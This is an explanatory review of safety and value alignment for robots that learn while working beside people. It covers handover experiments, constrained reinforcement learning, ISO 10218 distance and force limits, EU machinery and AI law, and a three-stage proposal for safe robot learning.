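# Safety and value alignment in human-robot collaboration when the robot is still learning

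## What is different about a robot that is still learning beside people?

In human-robot collaboration, people and robots work together in a shared space towards a shared goal. For example, a robot arm might pass a surgeon the next instrument, or hold one end of a plank while a fitter carries the other. In industry, the robot has usually run a fixed program, which engineers could test before anyone came within reach of the arm. Such testing gives less assurance when a robot learns on the job, because its behaviour changes with experience, including its interactions with people.

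### An arm that learns to pass a bottle

In *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016) trained a robot arm to hand a 1.5-litre bottle of water to people who approached it at different speeds. They had in mind elderly care and manufacturing workshops, where a robot might hand a wrench to a mechanic.

In each handover, the arm picked up the bottle and moved it to a set position while a depth camera estimated how fast the person's hand was approaching. The control program then drew values for seven settings. Four determined how stiffly the arm resisted being pushed or twisted, one determined how much of the load the person had to take before the fingers opened, and two determined the distances between which the arm followed the hand by camera. The person took the bottle, scored the handover from 1 to 10 or compared it with an earlier one,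 and walked away so that the next trial could begin. After the first 40 handovers, and after every 10 from then on, the program shifted its choice of settings towards those that people seemed to like. Over five complete training runs, the average estimated score rose from 6.8 to about 8. By the end, the arm was less stiff horizontally, and its fingers stayed shut until the person carried about 0.8 of the bottle's weight, up from half at the start.

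The experiment illustrates most of the field's terms. The state is what the robot can sense of the situation at a given moment; here, that includes the position of its joints, the force at its wrist, and the position of the person's hand. An action is the next command to the motors. The policy is the rule that chooses an action based on the state, and the reward is a number that rates the outcome. In reinforcement learning, the robot improves its policy by trial and error to collect more reward.

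Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, formalize the learning problem in the usual way, as a Markov decision process (S, A, T, R, γ). S and A are the sets of possible states and actions. T gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the robot's action, R is the reward function, and γ is a discount factor that makes later reward count for less. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

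The bottle arm fits this scheme only loosely, because a conventional controller directed its movements from moment to moment and learning changed only seven numbers. In newer systems, the policy is usually a neural network that issues every movement. In *Toward Human-Robot Teaming* (2025), a robot takes objects from people. At every step, its policy uses images from a camera on the robot's hand to produce a small change of pose and a probability that it is time to grasp.

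Nobody has a formula for a good handover, so Kupcsik and colleagues derived the reward from people's scores and comparisons. They fitted a statistical model to these judgments and used it to predict how people would rate settings the arm had not yet tried. The method therefore needed little of people's time, but the arm was optimizing an estimate of a few people's opinions about handovers of one bottle. Kupcsik and colleagues more or less concede this in their list of limitations.

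A robot can also skip much of the trial and error. In imitation learning, it copies recorded examples of the task. *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025) takes a similar approach. Its designers trained a policy on recordings of people and a robot doing craft work together, and the policy adjusts when and where the robot offers an object based on how the person's upper body moves. Developers can go further by starting with a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements, and adapting it to a particular job. *Learning to Assist* (2026) applies such models to assembly. In one task, a person bolts together a miniature chair, and the robot must recognise whether the seat or the back comes next so it can hand over the right bolts and screwdriver.

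None of this removes the safety problem. Saunders and colleagues point out that any gap between the demonstrator's behaviour and the robot's imitation of it can produce an unsafe action, and that later fine-tuning by reinforcement learning can introduce harmful behaviour that the demonstrations never contained.

### Four kinds of shared work

*Human-robot collaboration and machine learning* (Semeraro, Griffiths and Cangelosi, 2021) reviews 45 experiments published between 2015 and 2020 and sorts them into four task types. In object handling, the most common type (17 experiments), the person and robot hold the same object and move it together. For example, a robot keeps its end of a plank level so that a ball on top does not roll off. In collaborative assembly (15), the person builds something in steps, and the robot works out which step the person has reached and fetches or places a part.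 In handover (11), one partner passes an item to the other. Collaborative manufacturing (3) covers work that permanently alters an object, such as sawing with one partner at each end of the saw, or polishing a surface that the robot holds. The counts add up to 46 because one experiment belongs to two types.

The types of collaboration differ in how a robot's error affects the person. In assembly, a bad guess, such as bringing the wrong pipe, mostly wastes time. In handling and manufacturing, the partners constantly exchange force through the object, so the person feels a bad action in their arms at once. Handover mostly involves reading intentions, with a short and delicate moment of contact at the end. Every experiment in the review used a robot arm (or only the arms of a larger robot) and a single human partner, so the results may not hold on a busy shop floor.

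### How learning adds to the danger

Ordinary machines can hurt people, but a robot that is still learning can go wrong in at least three more ways. The bottle arm could have gone wrong in any of them.

A robot that is still learning may try a harmful action because it has never encountered it before. *Trial without Error* argues that a model-free learner, which does not predict the consequences of its actions, learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one. A penalty then comes too late to protect anyone the action has hurt, and it may not reliably prevent a repeat. In the paper's experiments, agents that were heavily penalized for forbidden moves, but not blocked from making them, kept making them at a low rate. In one game this happened because the agent forgot that the mistake was bad and had to repeat it from time to time to relearn this. The experiments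 used Atari games and old algorithms, so the rates mean little for a modern robot, but the argument that a model-free learner must first try a catastrophic action or a similar one does not depend on them.

Kupcsik and colleagues dealt with this danger manually. They restricted where the arm could move. They also started the grip setting midway between a value at which the fingers would only just support the bottle and one at which they would not let go until the person was bearing 1.2 times its weight. Both extremes lay five standard deviations from the starting average, so early trials were very unlikely to reach them. In the first 40 handovers, the arm had not yet learned anything, and the engineers' knowledge of bottles kept it from dropping the bottle on people's feet.

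A robot can earn a high reward while treating its partner badly, because the reward omits something that people care about. Rewards in robotics often measure very little. For one handover task, *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a reward from a binary classifier that labels side-view images as success or failure. This reward leaves out force, speed and the partner's comfort. The task seems to have used two robot arms, so the omission would have harmed nobody. If a person took the place of the second arm, the same reward would score a gentle handover and one that wrenched the person's finger equally, provided that the object changed hands. Scores given by people are richer, but they too cover only what the person noticed.

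Finally, the robot may change while its partner still relies on how it used to behave. The clearest demonstration comes from a software study, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), which paid online workers to sort objects into defective and sound ones with help from an automated adviser. The adviser was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern, such as blue squares, so workers could learn when to ignore it. Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers replaced it with a version that was right 85% of the time. Teams did worse than they would have with no update if the new version made errors on different kinds of objects, but better if it only made fewer of the old errors.

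Ordinary retraining does not prevent a model from making new errors on cases it used to get right. When the same researchers retrained a model that predicts hospital deaths on more data, its overall accuracy improved, but it failed on 60% of the cases that the earlier version had got right.

Evidence from robots is more limited but supports the same conclusion. In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people taught a mobile robot to recognise objects over several sessions. If the robot forgot what they had taught it, they trusted it less and thought it less competent as time went on. Participants in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) found that a robot that learned from their pushes and corrections understood them better and took less effort to work with than one that did not learn, but they did not find it more predictable. The change in grip in the bottle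 experiment is a small example of how even welcome learning can leave people unsure what a robot will do. A person used to fingers that open at half the weight will find one day that they hold on for longer. Kupcsik and colleagues say that their policy does not account for how people respond, or for how that response changes.

### Three ideas of success

Researchers from different traditions look at that arm and ask for different things.

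Engineers who come from machine safety ask whether anyone can get hurt, an approach we will call hazard control. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide its measures into those that prevent dangerous contact and those that limit the damage once contact happens. In practice, both kinds limit distance, speed and force. Hazard control succeeds when nobody is injured. How the robot acquired its policy hardly matters, which is an advantage because an arm too weak to break a finger stays too weak whatever movements it learns. But this standard doesn't measure whether the robot is useful, so a robot that stands still all day meets it fully.

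Constrained learning comes from within reinforcement learning. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, observe that most methods in that field maximise reward and pay no attention to safety constraints. The usual repair is to give the learner a second number, a cost c, which counts whatever it must avoid, and to put a ceiling d on it:

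maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, and E is the expected value. For the bottle arm, the reward might be the person's score and the cost might be how many times the contact force exceeds a limit. Success now means a good score within the budget, so a robot that stands still no longer succeeds. However, the constraint only limits the average cost, so a single trial can still exceed the budget and endanger the person. Stricter versions forbid any violation. Someone also has to specify c correctly, and an incomplete cost causes the same kind of problem as an incomplete reward.

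Research in the third tradition, generally called value alignment, studies whether the robot does what people actually want. Gu and colleagues use "safety value alignment" for the problem of making robots behave safely and in line with human intentions. Their example is a self-driving car that could reach its goal sooner by cutting into a queue, which would be wrong even if the car hit no one. Matching people's wishes and judgement is the most demanding of the three standards and much the hardest to measure, because people disagree, change their minds and sometimes misreport what they want. Gu and colleagues arrange safe exploration, safety value alignment and safe collaboration as three successive stages of a robot's development.

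The three standards address different questions, so readers learn little from a claim that a robot is "safe" unless they know which standard its makers had in mind.

### Being safe and feeling safe

The distinction between physical and perceived safety applies to all three. Physical safety is freedom from injury. Perceived safety is how safe a person feels near the robot, whatever the actual risk; a common definition combines how much danger people think they are in with how comfortable they are. The survey *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (2021) lists related terms, including trust, comfort, stress and fear, and four ways to measure perceived safety: questionnaires, bodily signals, observation of behaviour, and devices people use to report it directly. Perceived safety also depends on the setting. According to *Integrating Perceptions* (2025), people may want a delivery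 robot to keep further away than a robot that cares for them.

A robot's physical safety can differ from how safe people feel around it. In a virtual-reality workshop built by Coroiu and colleagues, 44 people sorted crates while a humanoid robot fetched and carried for them. The robot stopped whenever it came within a metre of anyone, so it never hit a person. Participants mostly said that it had kept enough distance, but the researchers suspect their question was flawed. Because collisions were ruled out, the distance was always technically sufficient, even when the robot came closer than people expected. The researchers also reviewed 20 studies in which people trained robots by feedback, and found that only one had measured perceived safety.

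People probably find it harder to feel safe beside a robot that is still learning. Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms*, found that people felt safer with an arm that kept to a fixed path than with one that replanned as it moved, at least when the arm's speed did not also depend on their heart rate. They also felt safer as they got used to the arm. A robot whose policy keeps changing moves less consistently and is harder to get used to.

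The bottle handover shows how an arm can be safe and still misaligned. The handovers that people liked least were often ones in which the fingers did not release the bottle and the person tugged at it for one or two seconds. No one was in danger, but Kupcsik and colleagues rightly counted these as failures. An arm may also deliver a screwdriver slowly and gently but with the handle pointing the wrong way, so that the worker has to turn it round before using it. A force sensor would not detect this error. *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026) describes a test for this problem, in which 12 participants had to drink from a mug or drive a screw as soon as they had the object in hand.

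The opposite case is an arm that has the right goal but carries it out dangerously. It brings the hammer the worker wanted, at the right moment and the right way round, but lets go before the worker has gripped it. *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2026) blindfolded its participants so that they could not make up for such mistakes, and ended each trial when the robot let go, whether or not the participant had hold of the object.

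Speed is a subtler example. People who took the bottle while moving strongly preferred quick handovers, and contact forces were higher in those handovers than in static ones. The learned settings happened to reduce both force and time, so in that experiment the handovers people preferred were also gentler on their hands, but the method did not ensure this. With a heavier or sharper object, people might prefer a handover that is less gentle, and an arm that learns only from their scores would then learn to perform it.

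## What do safety standards and laws require of robots that share space with people?

Safety standards for industrial robots follow the hazard-control tradition of setting limits on distance, speed and force. They also rely on an engineer being able to describe the robot's task before anyone starts work beside it. This suits a welding robot better than the bottle arm, whose settings kept changing as it learned.

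### From fences to shared floors

On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams, 25, climbed into a storage rack at a Ford factory in Michigan to fetch parts by hand because the automated inventory system was giving trouble. The arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him from behind (Posch, 2026, *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*). *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) lists a death at a car plant that year as the first in the country caused by a robot, and says the machine kept working for half an hour before anyone found the man.

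Factories put fences around robots and fit the gates with interlocks, switches that cut the power when someone opens the gate. Interlocks protect only people who enter through the gate. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over the fence and accidentally set off the robot arm that killed him. According to Posch, Urada's colleagues did not know that opening the fence would have stopped it. Three years later, an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back end of the robot crushed him three weeks after he had taken a one-week robotics course.

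The best official figures on robot-related deaths come from the United States. Layne, who worked at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched the federal census of fatal work injuries and confirmed 41 such deaths between 1992 and 2017. In 34 of them, the robot was stationary, meaning its base did not travel. In 32, the robot hit the victim while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance, and where the records described the job, it was usually minor, such as clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor.

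These figures are uncertain because the census has no code for robots, so Layne had to search short written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless". NIOSH had earlier announced 61 deaths for a shorter period, 1992 to 2015, and the counts presumably differ because they defined robots differently. Neither count includes the hours people spent near robots, so neither gives a risk per hour.

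Most of the deaths seem to have involved traditional industrial robots, so the count offers almost no direct evidence about robots that learn. The circumstances are still relevant, because someone who trains a robot has to pick up what it drops and reset the scene for the next trial, which puts that person within reach of a live machine much as clearing a jam does. Nonfatal injuries have a different pattern. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator, singles out finger amputations and recommends systems that can detect individual limbs and extremities, which a sensor that detects only whole people would miss.

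A more basic problem with fences is that they keep out the people the robot should be helping. Once manufacturers offered lighter arms that could sense contact, standards committees had to decide what would replace the fence.

### What ISO 10218 covers

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which has two parts (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2025). Part 1 is for the manufacturer and treats the robot as partly completed machinery. Part 2 is for the integrator, the firm that adds the gripper, workpieces and safeguards and puts the robot to work in a particular place. The division makes sense because an arm on its own has no task, and the same arm may be harmless holding a sponge but lethal holding a blade.

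The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 contained requirements for people and robots working together without a fence, and a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, supplemented them in 2016. The Robot Report, a trade publication, lists the specification's requirements for collaborative robots among the material that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated. But ISO still describes the specification as a complement to the main standard, and according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, it will probably become a standard in its own right.

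The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". According to IDEC, which makes industrial controls, ISO 10218 now refers to collaborative applications, which contain at least one collaborative task. This means that no one can buy a robot that is collaborative in itself, and an integrator who changes the task has to reassess whether people can safely stand next to the robot.

Much of the rest concerns safety functions, the parts of the control system that limit risk, for instance by capping the arm's speed or stopping it when a gate opens. According to Machine Design, the 2011 edition required only a few, whereas the 2025 edition requires more than 20. The standard also sorts robots into two classes. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, describes Class 1 robots as very weak machines that pose no significant hazard on a reasonable assessment, so their controls can meet a lower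 grade of reliability. Nearly all industrial robots fall into Class 2. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, notes that Part 1 now specifies a test for the maximum force of a Class 1 robot, so manufacturers have to measure that force.

ISO 10218 does not cover several of the robots in this field. It excludes medical uses, the healthcare of a person, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. The standard covers an arm that hands a wrench to a mechanic but not the same arm handing a bottle to a patient in a care home, although Kupcsik and colleagues had both settings in mind. Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482, and a replacement for its 2014 edition was in ISO's approval phase in June 2026. Part 2 of ISO 10218 also excludes the mobility hazards of an arm mounted on a moving platform.

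### Keeping far enough away

One substitute for a fence is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops so that it cannot reach a person while it is still moving. The system has to know how much distance is enough. In the form that engineers know from ISO/TS 15066, the minimum is a sum of six terms:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person can move towards the robot before it comes to a standstill.
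- S_r is how far the robot moves towards the person while the control system is still reacting.
- S_s is how far the robot then travels while braking.
- C allows for the part of a body, usually a hand or arm, that can get past the sensor's boundary before the sensor registers it.
- Z_d is the possible error in the measured position of the person.
- Z_r is the possible error in the position of the robot.

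S_h is the person's speed multiplied by (T_r + T_s), and S_r is the robot's speed multiplied by T_r, where T_r is the reaction time and T_s is the time the robot needs to stop. If walking speed isn't measured, engineers usually assume 1.6 metres per second.

As a made-up but plausible example, suppose the arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly to a stop in another 0.3. In that time the person walks 0.64 metres, while the robot covers 0.10 metres reacting and 0.15 braking. Adding 0.20 metres for C and 0.11 for the two measurement errors together gives a required distance of 1.2 metres, more than half of it from the person's walking. If the robot moves at half the speed and brakes equally hard, it stops sooner, so the person has less time to approach and the required distance falls to about 0.8 metres. Such systems therefore slow the robot in steps as someone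 comes nearer.

The formula doesn't depend on how the robot acquired its movements, but its stopping terms can become outdated as the robot learns. An arm takes longer to stop when it is stretched out or carrying something heavy, and a policy may learn to do either. If an integrator measures the braking distance using the robot's movements in its first week, that figure could be too short by the tenth.

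The method also rules out some of the most useful work. A robot cannot hand someone a bottle from 1.2 metres away. It can hold still while the person approaches, but if the arm moves during the exchange, the safety case has to allow for contact.

### Touching gently enough

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps force and pressure below limits set for each part of the body. The limits are in newtons, but a robot's controller mostly governs speed, so engineers usually use a simple model of a collision to convert the limits into speeds.

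Treat the body part as a spring with stiffness k, and let the person and the robot have effective masses m_H and m_R. They approach each other at speed v. The energy available to squeeze the spring is ½μv², where μ is the reduced mass:

μ = (m_H × m_R) / (m_H + m_R)

At the moment of greatest compression, the person and the robot are moving together and all of that energy is in the spring. A spring that has given way by a distance x holds ½kx² and pushes back with a force F = kx, so the stored energy is also F²/2k. Setting ½μv² equal to F²/2k gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

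v = F / √(k × μ)

For example, a robot with a moving mass of 12 kg might bump into someone's torso. This calculation uses an illustrative permitted force of 280 newtons, stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and effective mass of 40 kg for the person; an integrator would take the figures for the relevant body part from the standard. The reduced mass is 480/52, or about 9.2 kg. Multiplying it by the stiffness, 25,000 newtons per metre, and taking the square root gives about 480. The speed limit is therefore 280/480, or roughly 0.58 metres per second, which is less than half of walking pace.

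Halving the permitted force halves the speed limit. If the robot picked up a part heavy enough to double its moving mass to 24 kg, the limit would fall to about 0.46 metres per second. A speed limit calculated for an empty gripper is therefore too high when the robot is carrying something heavy, and a robot that learns to fetch new things will sometimes carry loads that nobody planned for.

The model has two other gaps that a learning robot could find. First, it assumes that the person is free to recoil. Someone pinned against a workbench cannot, and the motors may keep pressing after the first impact, so ISO/TS 15066 treats trapping separately from a passing bump. Second, the formula uses force, but injury often depends on pressure. A force of 280 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres of padding produces a pressure of 28 newtons per square centimetre. Through a screwdriver tip with an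 area of 0.1 square centimetres, the same force produces 2,800. If the robot learns to save time by carrying screwdrivers point first, it could stab somebody while keeping to its speed limit. The pressure limits exist for such cases, but the integrator can apply them only to contact surfaces that somebody has anticipated.

### Approving a machine that will change

Part 2 of ISO 10218 covers the hazards of a robot application during intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. When the robot follows a fixed program, the integrator runs the cycle, watches where the arm goes, lists what could go wrong and adds protection until the remaining risk is acceptable. If the robot is still learning, that list is out of date as soon as its policy changes.

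The obvious remedy is for the integrator to assume that the policy might command any movement the motors and safety functions permit, whatever the robot currently does, and to check that the worst of these movements would not injure anyone. This assessment remains valid however much the robot is retrained, provided that the tool, the load and the workspace stay the same. The drawback is that the robot must move slowly. If the arm might touch a person's torso at any point in its path, the limit of 0.58 metres per second in the example applies along the whole path, including the nine-tenths of it where contact never happens.

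This approach relies entirely on the safety functions, where standards are most useful. Engineers grade a safety function by performance level, from a to e, according to how often it is likely to fail dangerously. IBF Solutions gives level b as the usual requirement for Class 1 robots, which corresponds to between three and ten dangerous failures per million hours of operation. Engineers work out these ratings from factors such as how long a relay lasts and whether a second channel would catch its failure. A neural network fails when it meets a situation unlike its training data, not because it wears out. How often that happens depends on what goes on in the factory, and there is no accepted way to express it in failures per hour.

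This is why a common recommendation is to keep learning out of the safety functions. The learned policy proposes actions, and a simpler device with a safety rating, such as the shields described in a later section, enforces the limits. Products are already moving away from this approach. In September 2026 the American company Agility Robotics announced Digit 5, a humanoid that uses what the company calls "proprietary AI algorithms" to detect people and then steers around them, stops or sits down. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, relays the company's description and a promotional video, neither of which is a test. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reported in July 2026 that the chip designer Nvidia had announced a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data, halts the robot when conditions are unsafe and lets it continue when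 they are safe. The advantage of such systems is that a robot that can tell a passer-by from someone reaching into its workspace does not have to stop for both. But if a learned system decides who is in danger, its mistakes are safety failures, and the performance levels were not designed for mistakes of that kind.

Whether a retrained robot still counts as the machine that someone approved should depend on what the training changed. New behavior within the assessed limits needs no new approval. If the robot has learned to use a different tool or to lift heavier parts, the integrator has to reopen the risk assessment, because the contact calculation has changed. An update to the system that detects people needs the closest scrutiny, even when it improves the average score. Like the hospital model that Bansal and colleagues retrained, an updated detector could start failing on cases that it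 used to get right. For example, it might stop detecting people who are kneeling, on a line where the fitters kneel all day.

### European law on machines that evolve

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In the European Union, a manufacturer who follows a standard formally referenced by the authorities can presume that the product meets the corresponding legal requirements. For robots, most of those requirements will come from the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces a 2006 directive. Intertek, a testing and certification company, says the compliance date is 20 January 2027 and that this year's changes to AI law did not move it.

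The Machinery Regulation has specific requirements for "self-evolving behaviour", which IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* treats as central to the new rules. Broadly, Annex I of the Regulation lists safety components and embedded systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and their manufacturers need an assessment by an independent body. The category covers learned functions that protect people, not learned policies that only carry out the robot's task. A learned handover policy behind a conventional force limiter would normally fall outside it, while a learned person detector that triggers the stop could fall within it. It is less clear how "self-evolving" applies to a network that the manufacturer trained once and then froze, since it learned its behaviour but no longer evolves.

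Retraining a robot can also count as a "substantial modification" under the Regulation. Broadly, this is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan for and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs further protection. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, so a factory that fine-tunes its robot on its own data could legally become the manufacturer of a new machine. Planned changes within bounds set by the original manufacturer do not count, which gives that manufacturer good reason to plan for learning from the start and specify how far it may go.

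Until 27 July 2026, a robot with learned safety components faced a second set of rules, the EU's AI Act. The Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, which then included machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect that day and moved machinery to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly to products in Section B, and the detailed duties for high-risk systems are not among them. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, concludes that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

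The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which covers areas such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Monitoring and incident reporting matter most for a robot that learns, because they concern how the product behaves after it leaves the factory.

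If the Commission uses all the time it has, machines will spend about a year and a half under the new Machinery Regulation without these additions. An article in Social Europe, a political journal, criticized the change, arguing that AI now does work that mechanical safeguards used to do, so its failure can kill. The European Union states in the preamble that the additions must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Both positions are reasonable at this stage, and which is right will depend on the text of the Commission's requirements. The omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for other regulated products to the same date in 2028, so machinery did not get a longer delay than those products.

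The omnibus also changes a definition, which may matter as much as the change of list. A component is now a safety component under the AI Act if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The preamble adds that AI which only provides automation, convenience or better performance has no safety function, and that building AI into a regulated product does not by itself give it one. A handover policy that can swing a steel part at head height still meets the second half of the definition, because its malfunction would endanger people, though its maker could argue that it only provides automation. The case for excluding the policy is much stronger if a separate limiter makes the malfunction harmless, so the law gives makers some reason to add one, as engineers would recommend anyway.

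### When switching off makes things worse

Almost all the protective measures described so far work by stopping the robot. Power to an ordinary arm on a pedestal can be cut at any moment, because its brakes clamp shut and hold it in place. A two-legged humanoid stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. "If you do that with a humanoid, it can fall over and crush you," Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told a reporter for an article that appeared in Mint. Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kg).

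In the torso example, the contact limits permitted a bump that put about 1.6 joules into the body. By a rough calculation, an 80 kg humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor releases about 700 joules if it topples to the ground. Only part of that would reach a person underneath, but even a tenth would be more than 40 times the energy of the permitted bump.

The makers quoted in the article said they knew of no one who had been seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. But there has been little opportunity for such injuries, since these robots are only starting to enter workplaces, and Agility's robots at one car-parts factory still work inside a Plexiglas cage. Companies are trying different ways to make falls less dangerous. Neura Robotics says its 176-pound model will try to regain its balance after a fault such as a dead knee joint and, if it can't, will collapse in place.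 Agility's Digit 5 sits down instead. Dexmate's robot has no legs, and its battery and electronics are in a wheeled base to keep the weight near the floor.

To sit down in an emergency, a balancing robot needs power, working joints and a functioning balance controller for the second or two that the motion takes. A conventional safety function can fail harmlessly by cutting the power, but a balancing robot's safety function has to keep working through the emergency, which is harder to guarantee and to rate. Learning adds a further difficulty, because developers now often train the balance controller by reinforcement learning. If a monitor flags that controller as unreliable, another controller has to take over and get the robot down safely from whatever posture it has reached.

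No published ISO standard covers mobile balancing robots in industrial settings. In a proposal for new work, BSI, the British standards body, said that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. Prather's slides for the standards organisation ASTM, *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, put stability first among the safety concerns about humanoids. He suggests that bodies such as ASTM should define how to measure stability, while ISO and others specify how a robot must behave when it starts to lose its balance or meets someone unexpectedly.

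ISO's part of that work is draft standard 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Novanta, a company in the working group, says the group began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which fits Mint's report that ISO expects to publish a standard on the subject by mid-2028. In June 2026 the text was still a committee draft, open for comment within the committee. A wider round of comment and voting has to follow, so the requirements may change.

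The draft applies only to workplaces that keep the public out or restrict their access, so it does not cover the homes where some makers hope to sell their robots. It also covers only the robot itself. ISO plans to develop a separate document, the counterpart of Part 2 of ISO 10218, with rules for integrating a balancing robot into a particular workplace.

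## What does the three-stage proposal for safe robot learning say?

Standards limit what a robot may do near people, but they give little guidance on how it should learn within those limits. In 2023, Gu and colleagues proposed three stages for that learning. The robot first explores safely, then learns what people want and regard as safe, and finally works with them towards shared goals. The proposal appeared in Frontiers in Neurorobotics as a perspective, an article that argues for a point of view. Gu and colleagues ran no experiments and based their case on a review of other people's methods and a comparison with how children grow up.

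### Parents, teachers and collaborators

Gu and colleagues compare the robot to a newborn infant, who learns to walk with its parents, learns human values from its teachers, and later creates new things with collaborators. Each of these groups corresponds to a stage of the robot's development. The order is appealing because each stage seems to depend on the one before. Children have little need to learn to wait in a queue until they can walk, and they need to learn that kind of respect for others before they can work well with them.

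In safe exploration, a robot that enters a new environment has to gather information about it without harming itself or anything else there, including people, but it doesn't yet know which actions are safe. Several of the methods that Gu and colleagues review handle this by assuming some initial knowledge, such as a set of states known to be safe, a baseline policy that already works, or an accurate model of the robot. People can supply some of the missing knowledge. They step in before a dangerous action, much as parents do, and they can ask the robot what it has learned about its surroundings. The robot also asks questions and explains its behaviour.

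Safety value alignment requires a signal of how safely the robot behaved, which can be a cost, a reward or a label. Software can produce some signals automatically, for example when a car bumps into another or a robot breaks its arm. Others need human judgement, as with the queue-jumping car mentioned earlier. People demonstrate the task or judge the robot's attempts, and the robot infers their values and explains its decisions so that people can see what it has inferred. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of learning assumes people understand the dangers, and that good signals are hard to obtain when an action's effects appear much later or fall on others.

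Safe collaboration is both physical and cognitive. A robot holding one end of a plank has to carry its share of the weight and keep track of where its partner means to go. Gu and colleagues mostly describe gaps in this area. They criticise one study of a packaging robot because it relied on a highly engineered reward and never tested the policy in the real world or with people outside the training group. They want robots to give people feedback on the joint work as well as receive it. A robot might signal that the plank is tilting because its partner is lifting too fast.

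### Information in both directions

Gu and colleagues call the link between the stages "interactive behaviours", the ways people and robots influence each other. For example, a robot crossing a public square plans a path around pedestrians and signals to them to move aside, while they plan around the robot and signal back. The article uses "feedback" for any information that passes between person and robot, including a robot's explanation or hesitant gesture as well as a person's rating.

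Many robots that learn from people receive feedback but give none in return. For example, people scored the bottle arm's handovers, but the procedure included no step for telling them what the arm had learned from their scores. Gu and colleagues think this is not enough, for two main reasons. One is that complex tasks need a prohibitive amount of supervision if a person has to watch every movement to catch the dangerous ones. A robot that asks when it is unsure lets the person look away the rest of the time.

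The other reason is that teachers base their feedback on what they think the robot has learned. Gu and colleagues cite 2017 experiments by MacGlashan and colleagues suggesting that people's feedback depends on what the robot currently does. A trainer might praise a clumsy handover in the first week because it is an improvement, then criticise the same handover a month later. If the robot treats both judgements as fixed measurements of that handover, it will misread at least one of them. If the robot shows what it has learned, its teacher has a better chance of correcting the mistakes it is actually making.

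Both reasons are plausible, but the article offers little evidence that two-way feedback makes robots safer. Its example of robots and people aligning their values through two-way communication used a simple navigation task. It also cites ChatGPT, whose makers trained the model on human judgements and got safer answers. This is a loose use of "two-way", since the raters get answers but no explanation of what the model has learned.

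More fundamentally, success with chatbots is weak evidence that the same kind of training will work for a robot arm. Yu (2026), in *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction*, observes that someone who rates a robot while touching it is also part of the physics the robot has to control, whereas someone who rates a chatbot's answers is outside the system. As the person gets used to the robot, their ratings and the forces they apply change together.

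### Four open challenges

The first challenge Gu and colleagues list is robustness to bad feedback. People make mistakes when they say what is safe, several people may hold different values, and a malicious user may deliberately mislead the robot. These problems need different remedies. Averaging many ratings reduces the effect of mistakes, but when two people's values differ, the average of their ratings may suit neither, and an attacker can shift an average by exaggerating. Gu and colleagues mention adversarial training, in which developers train the policy against hostile inputs, but consider it not yet ready for real robots.

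Data efficiency matters because time with people is expensive. The article suggests building large datasets or simulations of people interacting with robots. In one mixed-reality system, people wear headsets and interact with virtual robots, which is safe but can cause fatigue and motion sickness. Progress on data efficiency is hard to judge because researchers count data inconsistently. According to Yu, they often combine simulated trials and human comparisons in a single sample count, although simulated trials take none of a person's time. Yu proposes that papers separately report the number of interactions, the minutes of human time and the number of participants.

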